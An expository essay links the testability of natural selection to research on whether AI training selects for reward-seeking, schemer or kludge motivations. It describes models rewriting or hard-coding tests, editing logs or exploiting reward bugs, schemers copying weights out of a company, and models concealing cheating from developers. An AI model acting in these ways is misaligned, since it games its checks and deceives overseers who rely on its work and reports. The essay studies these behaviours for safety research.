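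Suppose someone claims that a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. We can test this claim by tossing the coin a thousand times. But nobody would toss coins to test the general statement that a coin biased towards heads will probably land heads more often than tails. If the bent coin landed tails 600 times, we would conclude that it was not biased towards heads and keep the general statement.

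Waters concluded that the principle has no place in Darwin's theory. A biologist claims that some organisms are fitter than others and infers that the fitter ones will probably do better. A gambler who knows that a coin favours heads makes the same kind of inference without needing a special law of coins. If Waters is right, critics of the principle are attacking something that Darwinians can give up, and the claims worth testing are about which organisms are fitter, by how much, and why.

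Some of the mathematics of selection is equally safe from refutation. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* describes the Price equation, which gives the change in a population's average trait over one generation, as a simple statistical identity. When offspring exactly resemble their parents, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance Cov measures how far the two vary together. Imagine a population of two lizards that reproduce without mating, one with a tail of 4 centimetres and one with a tail of 6. Lightning kills the one with the short tail, and the other leaves two offspring. The covariance is 1 and w̄ is 1, so the average should rise by 1 centimetre, and it does, from 5 to 6. The equation is correct although the tails had nothing to do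 with the outcome. Its terms acquire a causal meaning only when a biologist adds assumptions about what causes what, and those assumptions can be false.

### Luck or a mistaken estimate

Because a propensity is probabilistic, the fitter type will sometimes leave fewer offspring. Biologists use the word drift for a change in a population that results from luck rather than from differences in fitness. The Stanford entry shows with an example how drift can protect a claim about fitness from refutation. Suppose biologists estimate that two types leave offspring in the ratio 7:3, but in the next generation the ratio is 5:5. The fitter type may have had bad luck, the estimate may have been wrong, or both. In theory the principle of natural selection could be false, but nobody would conclude that from one surprising count.

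To choose between bad luck and a bad estimate, we need to know how good the estimate was. If it came from counting offspring in earlier generations, those counts might also have been due to luck, and checking them against still earlier counts raises the same doubt. The entry argues that the only way out of this regress is to have some way to assess fitness without counting offspring. It therefore returns to the idea that the fitter organism is the one whose traits better solve the problems its environment poses, even though those problems are hard to list and weigh.

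Statistics can partly address the regress. If each of ten offspring has a 0.7 chance of belonging to the better type, an even split happens about one time in ten, so a 5:5 result is weak evidence against the estimate. With a thousand offspring, a 500:500 split would be almost 14 standard deviations from the expected 700:300, too far to attribute to ordinary luck. By the same reasoning, a past 700:300 split could not have been an accident between two equally fit types. The regress is therefore most serious when the counts are small.

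But this calculation assumes that each offspring's fate is independent of the others. A flood can drown hundreds of animals on one side of a valley, and statistically those deaths are closer to one accident than to hundreds. We also can't tell from large counts alone whether an advantage came from the trait or from conditions that have since disappeared. To tell that, we have to know how the trait works. Kettlewell could judge how conspicuous a moth was on a tree trunk, and his judgement would have stood even if both kinds of moth had survived equally well that year.

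### Law, necessary truth or research programme

If particular claims about fitness can pass or fail tests, what is the status of the general principle? Philosophers have defended three answers.

Brandon introduced the principle in 1978 as a law of nature. For it to be an empirical law, one that observation could refute, "fitter" must mean something other than "likely to leave more descendants". Defining fitness as the ability to solve environmental problems would meet this requirement, since animals that were better at finding food and escaping predators might conceivably leave fewer descendants. But no one has found a general way to combine how well an organism solves these different problems into one measure. And if "fitter" has a different meaning in each population, as Brandon's open correction term implies, the principle is a template with no fixed content that could be true or false.

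Sober accepts that the principle is a necessary truth but denies that this makes it useless. A 2011 version covers populations in which traits are perfectly heritable and no evolutionary cause besides selection is at work. If trait A is fitter than trait B in such a population, A will increase in frequency "in expectation". Sober holds that we can know this a priori, without observation, and that it still describes a cause. In a second example, if lions catch slow zebras more easily than fast ones, and nothing else affects the zebras' fitness, then fast zebras are fitter. We need observation to learn whether lions do catch slow zebras more easily, but not to see that the conclusion follows.

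Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg objected with an old joke from Molière, in which opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The claim is true but doesn't identify the actual cause, which is the drug's chemistry. Fitness, they argued, is likewise a stand-in for whatever physical traits are the actual causes. As an example of an a priori explanation, they described a mother who fails to divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. In their view, this explains her failure but is not a causal explanation.

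Elgin and Sober (2014), in *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory*, replied that every causal statement leaves out something important, and that leaving out why A is fitter doesn't stop A's fitness from being a cause. They added that a probabilistic causal claim doesn't imply that the effect is inevitable, so the strawberries are a poor model for natural selection. Their best point concerns Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, which Lange and Rosenberg did not discuss. Having five sons and five daughters is an ordinary fact about a parent and hard to dismiss as a stand-in, yet Sober holds that Fisher's conclusion follows mathematically from its assumptions.

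In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) argue that the fitness in biologists' predictive equations is a measure of evolutionary change, not a cause of it. If they are right, saying that one trait spread because of its higher fitness summarizes the change without giving its cause, and a causal explanation has to mention the birds, the soot or the lions.

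Díez and Lorenzano (2015), in *Are natural selection explanatory models a priori?*, argue against Sober's position in a different way. They state in full the assumptions behind explanations by natural selection. The explanation of why zebras are fast assumes that zebras escape lions by running and that escaping predators helps them reproduce. People had to learn both facts by observation. The conclusion follows from these premises by logic alone, but so does Galileo's law of falling bodies once a physicist has assumed the relevant force and the starting conditions. On their analysis, natural selection is no more a priori than Newton's mechanics.

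By 1990 Brandon had come to see the theory of natural selection as a research programme. On this view, biologists use the principle as a guide to look for differences in fitness and their sources in the environment, and the principle itself doesn't have to be testable. This is close to what Popper said in 1974. Caponi develops Brandon's idea in *La regla de Darwin* by comparing the principle to the principle of causation, understood as a rule of method. Scientists following that rule look for causes without setting out to test whether every event has one.

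Díez and Lorenzano develop a similar position in more detail. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the force. The resulting equation is different for a falling stone than for a pendulum, and experiments can test only these specific versions. If a stone falls more slowly than predicted, the physicist looks for air resistance and keeps the law. Díez and Lorenzano call such a law a guiding principle. They argue that the principle of natural selection works in the same way, and that biologists fill in camouflage, speed or food supply depending on the case.

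The comparison with mechanics is the most helpful of these proposals, but it excuses less than it may appear to, because a guiding principle still has to be justified by the success of specific versions that could have failed. Physicists can measure gravity and air resistance separately from the fall they want to explain, and a few kinds of force account for a very wide range of motions. If they had to invent a new force after every failed prediction, the complaints that critics made about Darwin would rightly apply to the second law too.

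### What a testable selection claim needs

Because of the difficulties with fitness, a selection claim must meet certain conditions before observation can count against it. These conditions apply not only to claims about moths but also to claims about machine training, such as the claim that a coding model's training selects for rewriting the tests instead of fixing the code.

1. **Describe the variants without mentioning their success.** "Dark moths" and "a tendency to edit test files" meet this condition. "The better adapted moths" and "whatever tendency training favours" do not.
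2. **State the environment, the population and the period.** Rewriting tests may pay while the test files are editable and stop paying once the developers lock them.
3. **Say how success now leads to more of the same variant later.** Moths inherit their colour. In training, the weight update has to strengthen the tendency itself, and the claim should allow for anything else that could strengthen or weaken it.
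4. **Say what produces the advantage.** Otherwise a long tail could get the credit for a stroke of lightning. Here the proposed cause is that the grader checks only whether the tests pass.
5. **Estimate the advantage without using the outcome it should explain.** Before training starts, an engineer can measure how often each approach passes the grader. The engineer should also choose the measure of success at that point, so that nobody can adjust it later to suit the winner.
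6. **Decide in advance how much to blame on luck.** Biologists can rarely replay the history of a wild population, but developers can repeat a training run from the same starting weights with different random samples. If the measured advantage implies that rewriting should take over in nine runs out of ten, and it takes over in two runs out of twenty, luck is no longer a reasonable excuse.

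## Definitions of a reward-seeker

The claim that training selects for reward-seekers is testable only if "reward-seeker" is defined without reference to success in training, so the term can't just mean "a model that gets a lot of reward." Researchers have proposed several better definitions, but they disagree about some important cases.

### Choices, beliefs and reasoning

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If a coding model faces a faulty test that only an incorrect program can pass, a reward optimizer writes the incorrect program. A model that writes a correct program and accepts the lower score is not a reward optimizer, so the definition excludes behavior we could observe. But Turner allows an agent to qualify without any internal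 representation of reward. A model with a habit of making tests pass would make the same choice, even if it didn't know that tests affect its reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris avoid this by including belief in their definition. They call a motivation an "X-seeker" if it favours the actions that the model believes will lead to X. A reward-seeker in this sense may score badly, for example by writing long answers because it wrongly believes that the grader rewards them. A model that earns high scores purely by habit is not a reward-seeker, and neither is one that keeps writing long answers after learning that the grader rewards short ones. Mallen and Shlegeris intend the definition only as a description of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and do not claim that the network contains separate parts corresponding to beliefs and motivations.

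*Physics of RL* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should emerge, focuses on reasoning instead. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, across a range of tasks, and then acts accordingly. The opposite extreme is a model that has memorised a good action for every training task and never thinks about reward. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check how often it mentions reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, use the word "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A model that metagames is not necessarily trying to please a grader, because it can conclude that somebody is probably grading it and ignore the fact.

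A model may also respond to a grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Under this definition, if researchers change those beliefs and the behaviour stays the same, the model is not seeking reward, however high it scores. This excludes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race, because the program had no notion that it was being scored. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, because models can be more or less aware of their situation.

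Their definition is broader than most because "grader" includes evaluations before release and monitors afterwards, as well as the process that assigns reward in training. It is also narrower than most because a result applies only to the kind of situation the researchers tested, since a model might think about graders when it writes code and about users when it chats.

A model's behavior can depend on its beliefs about the grader without the model being a reward-seeker. For example, a model that aims only to help its users might treat the grader's preferences as evidence of theirs. Højmark and colleagues deal with this by making the model believe that the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The direction in which the behavior changes matters too, because a model that always defied its grader would also act on its beliefs about what the grader preferred.

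The four definitions classify some models differently:

| Model | Turner | Mallen and Shlegeris | *Physics of RL* | Højmark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores well by rewriting tests out of habit, whatever it believes about the grader | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scores well by following its beliefs about the grader, but never reasons about them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tries to please the grader, but misjudges it and scores badly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
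| Seeks reward only to gain power later | Only while reward serves its plan | No | Yes | Yes, while a grader is present |

The second row matters in practice because, as Redwood Research points out, a model can store the results of earlier reasoning as habits, so it need not work out how to maximise reward at every step. It only has to behave in new situations as though it wanted reward. The causal definition seems the most useful of the four for testing the selection claim, because it specifies what to change and what should happen as a result.

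### Ends and means

The last row of the table depends on why the model wants reward. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "training-gaming" for a model that understands how its training works and deliberately tries to do well on some part of the process that assigns reward. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. The engineer might value good reviews in themselves, or might want them to get a raise and buy a nicer house. Similarly, a model can seek reward terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else.

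A terminal reward-seeker and a schemer can behave identically as long as getting reward serves the schemer's further aim. To tell them apart, developers have to make reward conflict with that aim. In one version of the honest test, they credibly offer a model high reward for a harmful act, and the model knows that they will retrain any model that accepts. A terminal reward-seeker should accept because it gets the reward now, while a schemer should refuse because retraining would ruin its plan.

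Even if the model believes the offer, a refusal is less informative than an acceptance. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a further type, the "influence-seeker", whose only aim is to keep shaping the model's behaviour. It would also refuse, as would a model that simply objects to the harmful act. Written reasoning may be inconclusive too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply to the work on metagaming, warn that such reasoning may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental.

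### What counts as reward

"Reward" is also ambiguous. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith breaks the reward process into steps. A system collects data about what the model did, an evaluator turns the data into a score, a computer stores the score, and the training algorithm uses it to update the weights. In training, a model that does well at one of these steps nearly always does well at the others, so Carlsmith usually treats them as one thing. When asked about this in the comments on *Physics of RL*, its author left open whether a reward-seeker thinks about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is in a certain memory location. The researcher Olli Järviniemi, reviewing Turner's essay, complained that "maximizing reward" does not seem to be well defined.

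The ambiguity does no harm until the steps come apart. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that wants a high number in the log files. If the only way to raise that number is to pass the tests, the model passes the tests, and training reinforces it. If it can edit the log directly, it will do so, but the edit has no effect on the reward that the algorithm actually uses, so the model gains nothing in training. Each possible object of reward-seeking implies a different prediction in some such case:

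| What the model wants | Revealing situation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A high number in the log | It can edit the log, but not the reward used to update its weights | It edits the log |
| The grader's approval | It can overwrite the score, but the grader would still dislike its work | It leaves the score alone and improves the work |
| A high reward in the weight update | A bug lets it overwrite that reward, although the tests fail and the log shows a low score | It uses the bug |
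| Influence over the model's later behaviour | It can get high reward now, but developers will then train the behaviour away | It gives up the reward |

These are idealised cases, and a real model's goals might blend them. Redwood Research uses "reward" loosely to include things very close to it, such as the score a reward model would give.

How far the model's concern extends matters as well. An episode is, roughly, a stretch of activity whose actions share a reward, such as one attempt at a coding task. A model may want reward for the whole episode or only for the action it is taking now. In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm reinforces an action taken at step t according to its return,

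Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and the two motivations agree. They can diverge if developers also give each action an approval score that counts towards that action alone. An action that gained 1 point of approval for itself while costing a later action 2 points would suit a model that cared only about the current action, but not one that cared about the episode's total.

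A reward-seeker may also care about reward beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers models that want reward for every copy with the same weights. To detect such models, developers can ask a model in a separate episode whether it cheated on a task it has finished, and reward an honest answer. A model that cares only about the current episode should confess, but one that cares about future episodes may keep quiet, because a confession would help the developers close the loophole. The post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a model that pursues reward for its own sake cares only about the current episode.

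Calling a model a reward-seeker also does not yet predict what it will do when there is no reward, as can happen after release. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that its behaviour is then ambiguous, though they think it may well act as if it were still in training. *Physics of RL* suggests that it might instead imagine what a good reward model would reward, and behave perfectly well.

### Turner's argument

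Turner argues that reward changes how an agent thinks but need not become what the agent wants. In an example from *Reward is not the optimization target*, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", none of which is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought, and the person would have moved towards wanting reward itself. An agent therefore becomes a reward optimizer most directly if it already acts partly for the sake of reward.

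Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's ways of recognising and grabbing trash. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it should, since its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, not about the button. An intelligent robot would also foresee that pressing the button would teach it to care about the button, after which it would collect less trash.

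One objection is that developers select for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that try to maximise it, so selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that pursues it. Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume conditions that real training does not meet, such as thorough exploration. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner says that if the theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

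Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later said this is not generally true of policy-gradient methods. The revised claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which shapes the network. The main argument still holds, because making an agent more likely to put trash away is not the same as making it want the button that delivers reward.

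Turner considers the objection that an agent might start thinking about reward early in training and have those thoughts strengthened. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could equally well think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it", yet nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls. The comparison is less convincing for language models, because thinking about a grader can help a model score well when the instructions are vague or the tests are odd, whereas the colour of a wall never helps the robot decide what to do. Turner grants that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking, since it could be useful in all of them, and that pretraining changes an agent's starting point in ways the essay had not analysed. Turner also expects agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive.

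### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that this argument does not hold even for the algorithms Turner had in mind. Those algorithms, such as policy-gradient methods, are "model-free": they adjust behaviour in response to reward without learning to predict what actions will lead to. Gwern argued that a model-free algorithm can still produce a policy that makes such predictions and uses them to get reward.

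In a thought experiment, a machine has two levers, and only the left one pays out. A simple network with no memory and no input learns by policy gradient to pull the left lever. The developers then stop training and secretly swap the levers. The network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely because it learned only a habit.

Developers could instead train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and switch which lever gives the reward many times during training. If they switched it again after training, with the weights fixed, the network would pull the wrong lever a few times, get nothing, and abruptly change to the other, because it has learned to work out where the reward is.

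A network that did this perfectly would follow the rules of probability. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that the developers have just swapped them. The odds in favour of a swap start at 1 to 99. A pull is four times as likely to go unrewarded on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should change levers after the fourth failure if we ignore the chance of further swaps.

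Gwern's example shows that a training algorithm that does not pursue reward can still produce a policy that does, but not that such policies are common. The second network also receives its rewards as input, unlike a language model in the standard setup, although a language model might use other clues to predict what a grader will reward. Pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so nobody can make the network choose between getting reward and doing the task. The example therefore can't show that the network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

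The remaining dispute is over how often training produces policies that pursue reward. Turner's essay itself says that reward can be an agent's target. Järviniemi similarly wrote in a review that it is not a tautology that models will care about reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

### The redescription problem

Mallen and Shlegeris's definition is clear, but they concede in a footnote that it can describe any behaviour. For each situation a model faces, let X be the action it takes there. The model is then a collection of perfect X-seekers, one for each situation. Economists can likewise say that a person maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Mallen and Shlegeris regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets them describe rigid habits and far-sighted plans in the same terms. But it also makes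 "the model was seeking something" true of every model, so the statement predicts nothing.

Suppose a model faces ten situations with two options in each, so that it could behave in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways. The claim that it was seeking something is compatible with all of them. The claim that it always chooses the option it believes will bring more reward is compatible with only one, provided that we know what it believes in each situation and that it never expects a tie. If we may decide afterwards what it believed, all 1,024 are possible again, because we can explain any choice by saying that the model thought the grader would reward it. To rule out any behavior, we therefore have to specify in advance both what the model seeks and what it believes.

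Mallen and Shlegeris suggest assuming that a capable, well-informed model correctly foresees the consequences of its actions. This will not always work. They describe a model that scores poorly because it refuses to hard-code an answer, which means writing the expected result into the program instead of computing it. Training might teach the model to want to pass the tests by any means. Or it might leave the model's wish to help unchanged and teach it, wrongly, that the developers like hard-coded answers. The model would hard-code in both cases, but if the developers convincingly explained that they do not want this, only the model that wants to help should stop.

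Because "reward" has several meanings, people can also protect the claim from refutation by changing which one they use. If a model could edit the log and doesn't, they can say that it wanted the grader's approval. If it then disregards the grader, they can say that it wanted a large weight update. Each hypothesis is reasonable by itself, but switching between them after every result prevents any of them from being tested.

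Motivations come in degrees. A model may pursue reward weakly, or alongside other aims that sometimes take priority, so passing up reward once does not show that it has no interest in reward. A researcher can allow for this by predicting a rate, such as the model siding with the grader in at least 70 out of 100 conflicts between the grader and users. If it does so in only 20, someone could still call it a weak reward-seeker, but that is a different and much less alarming claim.

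## The fitness of a motivation inside a trained model

Biologists can measure a moth's fitness by counting its descendants, but a motivation inside a language model has none, because training keeps altering a single set of weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from December 2025, proposes that a motivation succeeds by gaining control over what the model does.

The proposal grew out of a disagreement about what powerful AI systems will want. Some people expect them to pursue reward, others expect a patchwork of habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris noticed that all three groups rely on the same argument, that a model with the motivation they predict would behave in ways that training reinforces.

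### Influence and selection

The theory's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the model that affects its actions. In Turner's trash-collecting robot, one pattern might detect trash near the centre of the camera's view and trigger a grabbing movement. Motivations are also cognitive patterns. The definition of a motivation can fit any behaviour, so the theory's content has to come from what it implies about which patterns gain influence.

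A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the model's actions. To measure it, a researcher could remove the pattern, for instance by setting certain weights to zero, and see how the probabilities of the model's actions change. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

influence = Σ q(a) ln[q(a)/p(a)]

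Here p(a) is the probability of action a in the intact model, q(a) is its probability after the removal, and the sum covers all possible actions. If the removal changes nothing, the influence is zero.

Suppose a coding model meets a faulty test and can either write a special case to satisfy it or leave the code alone. Before training, the model writes the special case 20% of the time, or 10% with some pattern removed. The pattern's influence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.04. After training, the model writes the special case 80% of the time, or 10% with the pattern removed, and the influence is about 1.15. In this theory, selection means a gain in influence, so training has selected this pattern.

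The formula is offered only as an illustration, with a warning that such removals may not correspond to anything meaningful in the network. It also handles redundant patterns badly. If two patterns would each produce the same action without the other, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they control the behaviour. That could easily happen with motivations, because a wish to help the user and a wish for reward usually lead to the same code. The definition's clear merit is that it doesn't mention reward, so whether reward increases a pattern's influence remains an open question.

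### From actions to influence

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. A pattern inside the model affects the code, the code affects both parts of the reward, and the reward determines the weight update. The update strengthens the patterns that contributed to well-rewarded actions, which gives them more influence over the model's behaviour in deployment, when it does useful work inside or outside the company.

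To estimate a pattern's fitness, we work out which actions it leads to and follow the arrows on the graph. For a motivation, it is quicker to find what the model wants on the graph. Passing tests is a cause of reward, while praise from developers only shares a cause with reward, since good code brings both. Wanting praise is therefore fit only while the model earns it by writing good code, just as wanting a high number in the log is fit only while the model can't edit the log. A correlation between praise and reward in past data isn't enough to show that the motivation is fit, because the correlation must also hold when the model tries to get more praise.

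### Three kinds of maximally fit motivation

Under this graph, three kinds of motivation can lead to the best possible behaviour in training.

**Fitness-seekers** want influence over the model's behaviour, or something that comes just before it in the causal chain. Reward-seekers are fitness-seekers because, in the simple graph, only reward brings influence. In real training, a higher expected reward doesn't always bring more influence. Redwood Research gives the example of clipping, a common safeguard that stops one update from changing an action's probability by more than a set amount, usually about 20%. Suppose any reward above 5 reaches this limit. A one-in-ten chance of a reward of 100 has an expected value of 10, but it strengthens the behaviour only as much as a one-in-ten chance of 5 would. A guaranteed reward of 5 has half the expected value but about ten times the effect. So expected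 reward can be a poor measure of fitness in training, much as expected offspring can be in biology.

**Schemers** want some consequence of having influence. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a model that wants more paperclips in the world in fifty years needs to keep its influence until it can act on that goal, so it tries to score well now. They doubt that schemers are quite maximally fit. A schemer might sacrifice influence to copy its weights out of the company or to strike a deal with the developers, and it might mistake a trap for a real opportunity. Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some computation that makes it pursue fitness only while this serves its further goal. If that computation never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

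**Mixtures of narrow drives**, called kludges, reach a high score because each drive contributes part of it. One drive might be to satisfy tests, another to please the reward model, and a third to follow a formatting rule. The drives can be as simple as habits. Some matter only when the occasion arises, such as a wish to pass faulty tests. Others exist only in certain settings. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic produced a model that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

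The main argument against mixtures is that they work badly in unfamiliar environments. If a model knows what would score well in a new environment but none of its drives leads it to do that, training will strengthen any more general motive that does. The reply is that developers may use only a few kinds of grader, so a few drives are enough. Developers could settle part of this disagreement by training similar models with few or many kinds of grader and checking whether variety produces more general motives.

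Rewards can do little to decide among the three kinds. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward determines motives even less than it determines actions. A nice model and a deceptively nice one get the same reward, so reinforcement can do almost nothing to favour one over the other.

### Ten tests, one of them wrong

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that reports whether a given year is a leap year. The prompt includes ten tests, each worth one point. One test wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year. For now, assume there is no reward model.

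The developers want a model that writes the program its user needs. Such a model writes a correct function and scores 9. A model that wants to pass tests adds a line that treats 1900 as an exception, and scores 10. A reward-seeker adds the same line to get the extra point, and a schemer adds it to protect its influence.

| Motivation | Score with one wrong test | Score with ten correct tests |
|---|---|---|
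| To write what the user needs | 9 | 10 |
| To pass the tests | 10 | 10 |
| To get reward | 10 | 10 |
| To gain power later | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the faulty task and adds the exception in one of them. The average score is 9.125. The attempt with the exception scores 0.875 above average and the others score 0.125 below it, so the update makes the exception more likely. If the developers correct the test, all eight attempts score 10 and the update favours none of them. In this example, all the pressure against the intended motivation comes from faulty tasks. If one task in twenty has a wrong test, the intended motivation averages 9.95 and the other motivations average 10.

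If a reward model also deducts two points for suspicious exceptions, the model that aims only to pass tests still adds the line and now scores 8. A reward-seeker that predicts the deduction writes the correct function and scores 9, as do a competent schemer and a model with the intended motivation. A mixture of motivations would also score 9 if it included a strong enough drive to avoid suspicious-looking code. Reward-seeking outscores a narrower aim only where that aim loses points, and it outscores the intended motivation only where the grader penalises what the developers want.

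The kind of mistake a grader makes affects whether training favours cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic graders, defines a hack as an incorrect response that the grader accepts, and assumes for simplicity that the grader also accepts every correct response. The leap-year test breaks that assumption because it rejects the right answer for 1900. If it had accepted either answer, the honest function would also have scored 10. A grader that rejects correct work favours cheating even when the model could easily have done the job properly, whereas a lenient one does so only when the honest route is harder or more likely to fail.

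Developers can correct the grader or change the request. Inoculation prompting changes the request by telling the model during training to do whatever makes the tests pass. A model motivated to follow instructions then adds the exception because it was asked to, and it scores 10 like the rest. Mallen and Shlegeris also give two reasons why the intended motivation might survive without such help. Training usually stops well short of the best possible behaviour, and a mostly helpful model might have a minor habit of making odd tests pass, which would earn it the missing point.

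### Which parts of the theory could be false

The theory's core principle is that a pattern will be selected to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its selection. Since selection means a gain in influence, this amounts to saying that patterns gain influence to the extent that their behaviour causes them to, which is close to a definition. It isn't completely empty, because a pattern might gain influence in another way, such as by sharing weights with a different pattern that training is strengthening. But the theory's second component, the implicit prior, covers everything other than selection by behaviour. Any gain in influence must fall under one component or the other, so no result could conflict with the two together.

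The Price equation has the same structure. Its simple version assumes that offspring exactly resemble their parents. The full version, as Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it, is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where z is the trait and w is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The first term covers changes in how common each variant is. The second, an average weighted by fitness, covers changes in the variants themselves. Frank derives from this a general law that includes both natural selection and gradient descent, and says that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". An accounting rule of this kind can still be useful, because it obliges people to say which term they think is responsible for a change.

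A causal graph is easier to refute, since any of its arrows might not exist. Suppose developers audit a thousand coding tasks before training and find wrong tests in fifty of them. They train ten copies of a model on the tasks as they are and ten on corrected versions, then give all twenty new tasks with wrong tests. They predict in advance that only the first ten will have become more likely to write special cases, and by how much. If both groups change equally, wrong tests were not the reason. Perhaps the tests were right so often that both groups learned to trust them over their own judgement.

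This experiment meets most of the conditions for a testable selection claim. It describes the variants as kinds of code, specifies the tasks, identifies the source of the advantage, measures it beforehand and allows for luck. Transmission is the hardest condition to meet. More special cases on new tasks would show that some general tendency had grown stronger. But researchers would have to find a particular pattern inside the network and remove it to show that the pattern had gained influence.

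In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a sharper prediction from the grader's error rates. They use J for the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. In their model, incorrect answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, J is 0.6, so its mistakes should mainly slow learning. If it accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, J is −0.2 and the model should get worse. Developers can measure both rates before training, so this prediction could clearly fail.

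A single average can hide the problem, though. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that when the grader is itself a model, its errors are neither uniform nor independent. In the leap-year example, if we treat each test as the grader of one answer, the nine sound tests each have a J of 1 and the wrong one has a J of −1. Their average of 0.8 suggests that correct answers will win, but the incorrect answer wins for the year 1900.

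None of these predictions is specifically about reward-seeking, because three motivations tie at 10 in the graph. Without an extra premise to break the tie, the theory supports only the weaker conclusion that faulty grading puts the intended motivation at a disadvantage.

People can also protect the theory by adding arrows after they see the result, just as a biologist could choose Brandon's correction term after seeing which type had spread. Some extra arrows are reasonable. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* argues that a model that seeks reward for all its copies loses no reward if training episodes are isolated, but scores lower if it gives up reward on its own task to help another copy. That is a good prediction if someone makes it before the training run. Even then, the pressure could either narrow the model's goal to reward in its own episode or teach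 the model to hide the wider goal until later, and a calculation of fitness doesn't show which.

### Where the comparison with evolution holds

Some researchers think that training is literally a form of evolution. Grimmer (2026) argues in *Direct From Darwin* that Darwin's theory applies wherever there is inheritance, variation and differential reproduction or persistence, whatever the material. Grimmer proves that ordinary gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of an asexual population if we add a particular kind of random noise, which represents genetic drift. The simulated population is a cluster of slightly different weight settings around an average. The more varied the population, the faster selection moves that average, so the variance acts as a learning rate. The popular optimiser Adam needs a small change to its momentum term to fit this account.

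Grimmer's proof supports the analogy less than it seems to. Its "organisms" are complete settings of all the weights, so the competition is between whole networks that differ slightly. The behavioral selection model is about competition between motivations inside one network, and the proof doesn't show that these motivations behave like rival organisms.

The mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues comes closer, because its rival policies share one model. It matches the replicator equation only approximately under ordinary updates, but exactly if training uses the natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already connected this kind of training to the replicator equation. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls the equation an idealised simplification of what standard updates do.

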